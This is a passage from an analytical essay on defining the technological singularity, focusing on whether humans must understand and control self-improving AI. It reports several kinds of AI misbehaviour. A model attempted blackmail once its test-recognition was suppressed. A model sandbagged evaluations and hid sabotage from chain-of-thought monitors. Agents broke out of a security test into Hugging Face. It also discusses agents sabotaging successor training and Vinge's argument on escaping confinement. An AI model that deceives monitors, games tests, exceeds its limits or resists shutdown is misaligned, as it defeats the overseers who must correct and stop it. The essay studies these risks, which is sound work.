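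The fourth friction is time. A large training run can take three months or more, but in the calculation that gives a tenfold speed-up, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. To keep that pace, developers would have to make full training runs much shorter or avoid most of them, perhaps by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues mention both options and say it is unclear how far either can go. This seems to be the weakest point in the 17-month estimate, because adding researchers doesn't remove the training time that every new model needs.

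### The threshold for a runaway

Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably getting closer. They base this on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), which analyses a weaker event called self-sustaining acceleration. In this event, AI systems speed up AI progress on their own, without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, can't happen without self-sustaining acceleration.

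The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models on a single scale. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency in the long run, because both have roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% a point. They roughly estimate that the actual increase since coding agents appeared has been 9% a point. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about one and a half times as productive, so each round of the loop is weaker than the last.

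This conclusion depends on the assumption about research effort. If doubling the effort brought 1.7 doublings of efficiency instead of one, the threshold would fall to about 9%, which is the observed figure. That figure is a rough estimate and seems to have been rising. The loop has probably not become self-sustaining, but we can't conclude that it is far from doing so.

Cunningham and colleagues also use their models to correct Good's claim that an explosion would certainly follow. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the machine can improve only part of the process. For example, if two steps in training each used half the computing power and AI could improve only one of them, training would become only twice as efficient even if that step needed no computing power at all. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt.

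*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the same kind of threshold by analogy with epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case, and AI progress sustains itself if each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement. The paper's reproduction number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is one half, a gain of 10 leads to a gain of 5 and then 2.5, as in the chain that never reaches 120. Above 1, gains grow from one round to the next, although the number can fall below 1 again as easy improvements run out.

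Burtsev stresses that this threshold need not lie at any particular level of capability. A group of people and fairly limited AI systems could pass it before anyone had built a machine that matched the average human, and a human-level machine could exist for years without passing it. Companies could also pass it together when none of them does so alone. Suppose there are two equally matched companies, and each improvement at one leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

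### Why the length of each generation matters

Ord objects to the usual equations because they let improvements feed back instantly. Starting from A = 1, the equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year. But if developers need a full year to turn each improvement into the next system, adding A² each time gives levels of 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million in successive years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite on every date.

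He calls the time each loop takes the generation time. A singularity would require this time to shrink towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely to be possible. Even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for training runs and new hardware. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software tools around it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

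He considers a sequence of phases more plausible:

1. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of it, the generation time falls and growth accelerates.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches some ceiling, and growth slows down.

This is compatible with the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate, which would fit into the second phase, but it rules out extending their curve to infinity. The symbols also differ, because Ord uses r for the exponent of A in dA/dt = kA^r, which is 1 + λ − β in the other notation. With the averages above, both versions of r happen to be about 1.39, so they are easy to confuse.

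A process that never becomes infinite may still be dangerous. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. It would be hard to tell from early data whether growth was heading for infinity at a definite date. If a measure of AI rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the growth would clearly be faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern would never produce infinity at a definite date.

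This is another reason to leave a runaway process out of the definition of the threshold. A tester can compare a machine with the one it built, but nobody can observe that a process will continue indefinitely, and the measurements that would help predict this are rough.

### How each added condition lowers the probability

Every further requirement makes the whole less likely, unless the earlier ones already guarantee it. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, shows this by breaking Vinge's singularity into three events:

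- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within a century.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

B can happen only if A does, and C only if B does. The probability of all three is therefore

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen doesn't argue for exact values. He proposes ranges wide enough to include any reasonable sceptic or enthusiast: 0.1 to 0.9 for A, 0.1 to 0.9 for B given A, and 0.2 to 0.9 for C given B. More extreme values would, in his opinion, require an understanding of human thought that nobody yet has. He also gives a narrower set for people with moderate views, of 0.2 to 0.8, 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.8. Multiplying step by step gives these results:

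| Events required | Wide ranges | Moderate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| A and B | 1% to 81% | 4% to 64% |
| A, B and C | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

The lowest result, one chance in 500, comes from using the lowest probability Nielsen allows for each of the three events. He thought even this was high enough to take seriously. The ranges date from 2011, and AI's progress since then is a good reason to raise the lower figures for A.

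The threshold definition requires less than B, because one better successor is enough and it need not arrive quickly, and it leaves out C. On the same estimates, it is at least as likely as A and B together, provided that "human intelligence" means the same in both. The stricter version adds two more factors. Suppose there is an 80% chance of parity, an 80% chance that a human-level machine can build a better one, and a 50% chance that humans then understand the process. The probability falls from 80% to 64% and then to 32%. If the chance of control is also 50%, it falls to 16%.

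These figures are only an illustration. Each factor has to be estimated assuming that all the earlier conditions hold, and the last one shows how overlooking this can distort the total. People who understand a process may be much more likely to control it than people in general, so the final factor might be 0.8 instead of 0.5, which would make the total about 26%.

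## The requirement that humans understand the process

The stricter version of the threshold definition adds that humans must understand the process. Because the combined definition has no known author, nobody can look up why this condition was included. The wording also doesn't specify what "the process" is or how well people must understand it. Depending on how these are interpreted, the condition can be almost trivial or impossible to meet.

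### What the condition could be for

One likely purpose of this requirement is to exclude accidents like the one that surprised Vinge's imaginary researchers. If they lost their notes, they might never be able to repeat it.

But an accident can quickly become a repeatable method if the researchers kept a record of their settings, because they could run the same program again the next morning. A definition therefore has to specify whether humans must understand the process before the event or can come to understand it afterwards. If understanding it afterwards is enough, the condition excludes very few accidents in software, because computers keep good records.

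The requirement could also be meant to exclude ordinary reproduction. Parents create a human-level intelligence without knowing how a brain forms, but they use a reliable method that people have repeated billions of times. Reproduction therefore meets the requirement if understanding means having a repeatable method. Requiring people to be able to explain how the resulting mind works would exclude reproduction, along with every other method whose results nobody can explain.

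### Making the first system or making its successor

"The process" might mean building the first human-level system. People do that work, so others can at least ask them about it. It might instead mean building the successor, where the machine makes the important design decisions.

In an essay for the collection *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) described how people would hand over the design of machines to a machine. They would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and then, at a small extra cost, one with that of "the baby Newton and better". They would educate it, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. At this last step, people would contribute only the request, knowing that such requests lead to better machines, much as a customer knows that an order to a tailor leads to a suit. If that knowledge counts as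 understanding how the successor is made, the requirement is trivial to meet.

The condition becomes much harder to meet if people have to follow the design itself, though ability may not be the main obstacle at first. Following an idea takes less ability than having it. Students learn calculus in a few months, although Newton and Leibniz needed years to develop it. People might likewise understand a successor that they could not have designed.

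The amount of work to follow is a more serious problem. By one estimate, a single leading developer's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. If the company had 2,000 human researchers, each would have to follow as much work as 10,000 researchers would produce. They could read summaries instead, but the same machines would probably write them.

I. J. Good expected people to understand less once machines designed their successors. In his 1965 paper, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine's behaviour would be "partly explicable" by his own theory of how brains store memory and meaning. But ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

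"Humans" should mean people collectively, whichever process the condition refers to. No single engineer can explain every part of a modern computer, so a definition that required one person to understand everything would exclude most advanced technology.

### Recipe, prediction and explanation

People can understand how to make something in at least three ways:

- Recipe: they know a series of steps that works, and they can repeat it.
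- Prediction: they can say in advance what the steps will produce.
- Explanation: they can say how the product works, which for an AI system means how it reaches its answers.

People can produce, predict or explain a result without being able to do all three. Bakers made leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing what caused them. The engineers behind Deep Blue could explain how it searched for a good move, but they didn't play well enough to predict which move it would choose.

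The main methods for creating a human-level machine differ a great deal in what their users would understand:

| Method | Recipe | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct programming | Yes, in the code | Good for simple programs, worse as the parts interact | Good, because somebody wrote each rule for a reason |
| Brain emulation | Yes: scan a brain and copy it | Good: the copy should behave like the original | Poor: the copy is as hard to explain as the original |
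| Artificial evolution | Yes: vary the programs, test them and keep the best | Limited: the winners will do well on the test | Poor, unless somebody studies the winners afterwards |
| Training a neural network | Yes: choose a network, data and a measure of error | Partial: better for average error than for particular abilities | Partial |

Brain emulation is the clearest example of how engineers could know how to build a human-level machine without knowing how it thinks. They could copy a physicist's brain accurately and still have no idea how she comes up with a new theory. The copy would make this easier to find out, because they could pause it and record every simulated neuron, but they would not need to do so to make the copy.

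Artificial evolution is a similar case. The New Atlantis reported a talk in which Chalmers called simulated evolution the most plausible way to produce a self-amplifying intelligence, and thought direct human methods wouldn't work. If he was right, a definition that requires explanation would exclude the likeliest route to the singularity, because evolution is one of the two routes that explain the least.

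### Training without an explanation

Engineers build today's leading AI systems by training them. They choose the structure of a neural network, the data and a way to measure error. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, a little at a time, to reduce the error. The engineers can explain the procedure line by line, but they don't choose the numbers that determine what the finished system does.

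Training is a recipe that developers can repeat, and they have extended it for years by using more data and computing power. They can use small models to estimate how far the average error will fall in a larger one, but they can't infer from the lower error exactly which abilities the larger model will have. Nobody can yet explain in full how a large model reaches its answers.

A method can be repeatable and extendible even if no one can explain what it produces. Suppose a laboratory trains a machine that equals the average human, and the machine designs a better one. The laboratory repeats this three times and publishes its method, and two rivals get the same result. Under the stricter definition, this still would not count as a singularity if understanding the process requires being able to explain the machines it produces.

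If researchers work out ten years later how the original machine thought, then either the singularity happens at that point, although nobody has built anything new, or it happened ten years earlier and nobody could have known at the time. Neither answer works for a threshold that people are supposed to be able to check.

A full explanation is also more than people require of one another. Neuroscientists can't explain how an engineer gets a good idea, but companies rely on engineers anyway.

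The most workable reading is that people must have a procedure for making the first system. This excludes an accident that nobody can repeat and includes a breakthrough achieved through training. It doesn't exclude reproduction, but the rule that people must engineer the new mind already excludes it. The drawback is that the condition then adds very little to the requirement that people create the machine.

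### Who needs to understand the design

Good thought engineers would need more than trial and error to design an ultraintelligent machine. Near the start of his 1965 paper, he wrote that designing one requires us to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". Much of the paper develops a theory to provide that understanding, based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons firing together represent things in the mind.

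This was a forecast about what the work would take, and he didn't include it in his definition of the machine. He also left plenty of room for experiment, expecting engineers to find the right settings, and even the right general approach, by successive approximation. He was right that large neural networks that handle language well would be important. But developers built them without his theory or any complete account of the brain, so he now seems to have overestimated how much understanding was needed, at least for systems as capable as today's.

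In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) move the requirement from people to the machine. Their one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion is an AGI smart enough to understand its own design. A machine that could only do household jobs would not be enough. They date the start of the explosion to when a sufficiently qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory", and don't count the years of preparation before that.

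The argument that an AGI as good as the best humans would understand AGI design depends on two assumptions. The first is that an AGI has every form of intelligence that humans have, and the second is that at least some humans would understand AGI design by the time AGI exists. The second is the weak point, because people might reach AGI by training and be unable to explain the result. A machine that merely equals the best human researchers couldn't explain it then either.

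That machine could still use the recipe. It could change the data or the training procedure, retrain, and test whether the new system was better, as human developers do now. It therefore probably does not strictly need a full explanation of how it works. A definition in LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* can accommodate this. In it, an agent analyses "the processes that produce its intelligence", improves them and creates a successor that does the same. For a trained system, those processes could include the training procedure, which people understand far better than the network it produces.

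### Whether people could follow what comes next

Vinge expected human understanding to fail altogether. He wrote that science-fiction writers, who try to imagine in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even in his most pleasant scenario, where superhuman machines grant every safe wish, people live in "a new universe we never really understood".

Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He uses the example to distinguish fast minds from better ones, but it also suggests that people might never understand a far superior mind, however long they studied it.

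If "the process" includes everything that follows the first successor, and Vinge is right, nothing could meet the stricter definition. But the definition requires just one better machine, which might be only slightly better than an average human. We can infer little from the dog example about whether expert engineers could understand such a small step.

Singularity Utopia (2013), a pseudonymous enthusiast, takes the opposite view in *Singularity Defined and Refined*, arguing that Vinge and Kurzweil's biggest mistake is to think the singularity is beyond human comprehension, and that explosive intelligence "should logically increase comprehension for everyone". The essay offers little support for this beyond the claim that being unfathomable is unintelligent, which doesn't follow, since a mathematician may be unfathomable to a five-year-old without being stupid.

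Good's 1965 paper contains a better argument. He wanted the machine to be fluent in ordinary language partly so that, once its instructor had taught it, it could "teach the instructor rapidly". Such a machine might be able to explain its designs to people, even though people can't explain calculus to a dog.

A good teacher must know the subject, however, and a machine may not know how it reaches its answers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point to earlier research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. When researchers asked a language model to add numbers and describe its method, the description had little to do with how it had got the result. People, too, often invent reasons for their choices. Researchers who want to find out how a system works therefore need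 some way to look inside it as well as asking it.

### Reading a model's unspoken concepts

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that the language model Claude has a small set of internal patterns it can report, hold in mind and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside them. They compare this arrangement to the one described by global workspace theory, in which the human brain makes a little of its information available to many specialised systems at once.

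A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and changes this vector step by step as it passes through the network's layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every word it might produce next. The team's method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a vector in an earlier layer makes the model more likely to say, now or later:

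1. Choose a layer, and calculate how a tiny change in its vector h would change the final vectors at that point in the text and afterwards. The result is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 sample texts, which gives a single matrix J for that layer.
3. Multiply any new vector from the layer by J, and convert the result into word scores in the usual way.

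J is the average of ∂h_final/∂h, and the scores come from Jh. The averaging matters because a pattern that makes the model output "spider" on average, across many different texts, is a better candidate for the concept of a spider than one that does so in a single text for some peculiar reason.

The researchers then changed the patterns to see whether the model used them. They gave it the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared on the lens, although it was in neither the sentence nor the answer, 8. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Replacing the "France" pattern with the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. These tests are good evidence that the patterns help cause the answers.

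In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's internal representation of each item into these patterns, which the lens can read, and the rest. The patterns accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet swapping them for another item's patterns put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped the rest.

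The findings also led to a successful prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without an interruption. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a model trained only on how to reflect on its decisions after an interruption became less dishonest in the original, uninterrupted tasks. A theory that predicts the effect of a new kind of training is much closer to an explanation than a list of correlations is.

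### How much remains unexplained

The lens can usually read no more than about 25 patterns at a time, and these never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the model researchers understand, because a small pattern can have a large effect and other tools reveal other parts of the model.

When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on reasoning with several steps fell almost to zero. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in good Spanish.

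Even where the lens works well, it lists words without showing how the model combines them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" suggest a line of reasoning, but a person has to infer the connections. The standard version can name only concepts that are single units in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what determines which concepts enter the set. They warn that a harmful habit might become so automatic that it never appears there.

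Outside experts were impressed but cautious. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, which anyone can download. In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, he accepts that models have such a space but not every detail the paper claims about it. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness write in the same collection that neither they nor the Anthropic team expected the results. They add that developers are building systems "whose internal workings routinely surprise them". Nobody at Anthropic designed this structure, which emerged during training, so the company had built and sold the model before it knew the structure existed.

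One experiment suggests that people may need some explanation to check the other conditions. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office, where it learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with recognising a test, the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

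It still declined in the large majority of runs, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. But the original score of zero was partly misleading. A machine's results on a test of human-level ability could be misleading in the same way if it behaved differently when it recognised a test. This is a good reason to want explanations as part of the evidence for parity, but not a reason to include them in the definition of the singularity.

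### When written reasoning reveals less

An easier way to follow a model's reasoning is to read it. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have people or other AI systems check this text for signs of misbehaviour, and they call a model more monitorable if the text is more likely to reveal misbehaviour. The lens, by contrast, can pick up concepts that the model never writes down.

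In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a longer OpenAI document that calls the decrease "substantial".

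Much of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. In those tests, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

The same overview describes Astra as better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model has also become better at avoiding them.

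OpenAI's researchers had anticipated the problem. Gizmodo notes that several of them, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI. OpenAI now says the results show the importance of methods that go beyond reading chains of thought.

Future model designs could make written reasoning even less informative. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers more than once, so they can do more work before writing anything. Fortune (2026) interviewed safety experts who were alarmed that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. They were not necessarily worried that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting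 organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

Developers' methods for building their systems can therefore improve while their understanding of those systems gets worse. If the stricter definition required developers to explain their systems, one model could meet that condition and its more capable successor could fail it, even if the same people had built both.

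## The requirement that humans control the process

The stricter version of the threshold definition also requires humans to control the process, which is the opposite of what many people mean by the singularity. Mucci, in *What is the technological singularity?*, an explainer on IBM's website, defines it as a theoretical scenario in which technological growth becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible", perhaps so fast that people could not foresee, mitigate or halt it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field's main debates, is closer to the threshold definition when he describes AI systems that reach human level and then develop systems that surpass it. But he also describes the singularity as the point after which AI development is "out of human control and hard to predict".

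The same event can therefore count as a singularity under one definition and not under another:

| What happens | Looser threshold definition | Stricter version, with control | Definition by loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human-level machine designs a better one, and people can halt the work | Yes | Yes | No |
| A human-level machine designs a better one, and nobody can halt the work | Yes | No | Yes |
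| People can halt any single project, but nobody can halt the industry | Yes | Depends on what "the process" covers | Yes |

These answers assume that people understand the process and that the machines go on to become superintelligent, which both Mucci and Müller have in mind. Two people could agree about every detail of the first event and still disagree about whether it was the singularity, because people's ability to switch the machine off could be part of one person's reason for saying yes and the other's reason for saying no.

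### What people might control

"Control" could refer to any of three powers:

- Control over building: people decide whether and when to make a system.
- Control over a running process: people can stop the work once it has begun.
- Control over behaviour: people determine what the finished system does.

People can control whether a system is built without controlling how it behaves. A company could freely choose to train a system and then find that it pursues goals nobody intended. It is also possible for companies to control their own systems without anyone controlling whether development continues. For example, ten companies might each have a system that does exactly as it is told, but none would dare to stop while the other nine continued.

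Control over behaviour can also mean more than obedience. Müller distinguishes a narrow control problem, which is how people can remain in control of a superintelligent system, from a wider one, which is how to make sure that a system turns out to be good by human standards. His example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but he hadn't considered that his food would turn to gold too.

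Requiring only that humans control the decision to build the machine is too weak. Under the definition, people create the first machine, so somebody normally chose to build it, and the requirement would exclude little except accidents. It would also not cover the successor, which the machine designs. Requiring that humans control a system's behaviour is too strict, because nobody can check in advance how it will act in every situation. That requirement also concerns the product more than the process.

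The power to stop a running process fits the wording best. It is also the easiest of the three to test, since a tester can order a halt without warning and time how long it takes. However, a machine that recognised the test might cooperate only during tests.

Stopping a process requires an off switch and somebody who notices that something is wrong, has the authority to intervene and acts before it is too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time.

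Competition might also make a company unwilling to stop. On Chalmers's account, a capacity doesn't have to be used, so a company still controls the process if it could halt a project but refuses to because a rival would overtake it. This separates unwillingness from inability, which is useful because better technology could help a company that is unable to stop, but an unwilling one needs a different incentive, such as an agreement with its rivals.

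The requirement doesn't say which humans must control the process. This matters more than it did for understanding, because engineers can share the understanding of a machine between them, but control by a few people can leave everyone else with none. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. In the longer run, automating the work of government could also let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would meet the control condition as written. A definition could require wider control, but testers would then have to judge political institutions as well as machines.

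### Early views on keeping control

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing (1951) predicted that it would not take long for thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore thought people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

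*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists this passage under the heading of a potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover. Turing expected the machines' abilities to grow quickly, but he was a little less definite about the takeover, saying only that it would come "at some stage". His wording allows for a long period in which people remain in charge of machines cleverer than themselves.

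The same talk describes several ways to control a machine while it is learning. A schoolmaster would teach it using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A mechanic who suspected a fault could return the machine to an earlier state and have the schoolmaster repeat the lessons from there. Turing also wanted to give each machine a random series of 0s and 1s to use when making choices. An experimenter could fix some of these choices and so control the machine's development "to some extent".

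Turing imagined an experimenter fixing ten of a machine's choices, each with two possible outcomes. A machine left to chance would make the same ten with probability (½)^10, or one in 1,024. In a group of about a thousand machines, one would probably develop as well as the steered one, and others might do so by a different route. In another broadcast that year, Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, but added that people should feel humbled even if this kept the machines subservient. He thus proposed ways both to shape a machine's behaviour and to stop it, though he apparently didn't expect either to work forever.

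I. J. Good wrote in a 1965 paper that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

In Good's account, only the benefit to humans depends on the machine being docile. A machine that wasn't docile could still design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good therefore allowed for an intelligence explosion without human control, which the stricter definition would not count as a singularity.

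Good's proposal is also partly circular. People would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to trust its advice before they could control it. This could still work if the machine were already docile, but Good's condition doesn't explain how to make it so. His earlier work had at least raised the question of what goals the machine would have, and Muehlhauser lists Good's 1959 paper under the need for "human-friendly goals".

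According to Gizmodo, people who quote Good's paragraph almost always leave out the condition that the machine be docile. They also omit the paper's opening sentence, which claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Anyone who believes that claim has a strong reason to build the machine even when its docility is uncertain. The belief also makes it much harder for people to use their simplest form of control, which is deciding not to build it.

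Vinge thought people had already lost that form of control. In his 1993 symposium essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because it followed from human competitiveness and what technology makes possible. Yet he also called people "the initiators", who could set the initial conditions and make some outcomes less harmful than others. He compared the process to an avalanche, which a person can set off with something small but can't then stop.

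Vinge had little faith in confining a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited access to the outside world, by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One minute for the captors would give the prisoner nearly two years to think. Vinge expected the prisoner to come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. He also doubted that building rules into the machine would keep it safe, because he thought that any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would then favour the more dangerous machines.

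The prisoner example depends on the enormous difference in speed. The threshold definition requires only a successor slightly better than an average human, which would be much easier to contain. Vinge's argument about competition doesn't depend on the difference in speed, and it seems more serious for the companies now building AI.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon distinguished controlled from uncontrolled intelligence explosions in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They argued that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. They saw the main task as giving AI systems desirable goals before the systems improved too far for anyone to control. If that worked, people might lose the power to stop the process and still be content with what it produced. It is doubtful whether this should count as control,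 since a parent who has raised a kind and sensible child doesn't control the adult.

### Part of the meaning or a hope about the outcome

The control condition could be part of what "singularity" means, or it could express a hope about how the singularity will turn out.

The best argument for including control in the definition is that some words, such as "landing", apply only to successes. A plane that reaches the ground with nobody in control has crashed, even if it comes down on the runway. Similarly, if the singularity is meant to be something that people achieve, a machine that escapes and builds better machines on its own doesn't qualify. Including control could also be useful in practice, because companies and governments sometimes treat definitions as targets, and this requirement would prevent anyone from claiming a disaster as a success.

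Control also makes the other conditions easier to check. To find out whether a machine matches the average human, testers have to be able to run it, stop it and run it again in different settings, which they can hardly do if it has escaped. This is a good reason to want control during the tests, but a machine that can't be tested could still match human ability.

An argument for treating control as a hope rather than a requirement is that the stricter definition excludes the worst outcome. If a human-level machine designed a better one, the better one designed another, and nobody could stop them, the singularity would not have happened under that definition. This conclusion would be absurd, and it would also be dangerous if laws or emergency plans took effect only once the singularity had begun.

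People can also lose control later. A company might be able to stop its machines on Monday but not on Friday. Either the singularity ended during the week, or it was an event that happened on Monday, in which case the definition guarantees control only for that day. This is less of a problem for parity, because a machine that matched the average human on Monday can still do so after it escapes.

Control can also be partial. Müller describes a machine's autonomy from human control as a matter of degree. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish deviations from two more serious kinds of loss: bounded loss of control, which can cause great damage but which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and strict loss of control. They describe the 2026 incidents that began with AI systems inside the companies as the first real-world series of bounded losses. If any loss of control were enough to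 fail the condition, the leading companies would already have failed it, but if only strict loss counted, a company could have repeated serious accidents and still pass.

The second reading seems better. "Controlled" and "uncontrolled" work well as descriptions of a singularity, as they do for Muehlhauser and Salamon's intelligence explosion, and they let people say that the event went badly without denying that it happened. The same reasoning counts against definitions that require loss of control. Mucci suggests thinking about the singularity so that humanity can steer AI development in its own interests. But if the singularity is uncontrollable by definition, people can steer only before it arrives, and steering well enough would mean it never arrived.

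### How control could weaken

Humans may find it harder to keep control as AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. Chan and colleagues argue that people who take less part in the research could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. A researcher who only reads summaries may not know what normal results look like, and so may miss an oddity that someone who trains a model every week would probably notice. Companies might avoid this by keeping people in practice, as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot, but the practice would take time, and their rivals might not do it.

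Companies could also use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could corrupt the development of its successors or get around the measures meant to contain it. They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond the limits of a security test and broke into Hugging Face.

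Pistillo and colleagues call the first of these dangers a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent could influence the training of the next system and sabotage the tests meant to reveal the problem. The company would then use the new system to develop its successor. Each generation could be as misaligned as the last and more capable. If this happened, the company would gradually lose control of the whole process, not just of one system's behaviour, even though somebody there had approved every step.

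The argument assumes that misaligned systems would pass on their goals, but they might not. If a company doesn't know how to give a system the goals it wants, the system may not know how to do that for its successor either. This is only slightly reassuring, because the successor could still end up with different bad goals.

A better reason for optimism is that AI could speed up research on safety as well as capabilities, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Time matters because, as Müller notes, the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence depends largely on how quickly it develops.

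*The intelligence explosion revisited* argues that the transition to machines more capable than people would probably be slow rather than explosive. It distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, but human techne has improved enormously and varies more from person to person. If machines have to overtake people in techne, they would pass the least capable people long before the most capable, and human organisations could control AI because the transition would be prolonged.

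This is plausible as far as speed goes, but a slow transition helps only if people use the time to keep control. They could instead hand over control gradually.

### Handing over the decisions

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies. They consider it complete when these agents develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation.

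Handing the whole process to the machine would be the clearest evidence that it meets the successor condition, because nobody could say that people had done the important work, but it would also be the clearest failure of the control condition. Under the stricter definition, the machine must do enough of the design to deserve the credit, while people keep enough authority to stop it. Both requirements can be met if people hand over the design work but still make the decisions.

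Pistillo and colleagues divide the handoff into three parts, which have progressed at different speeds:

| Part of the research | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
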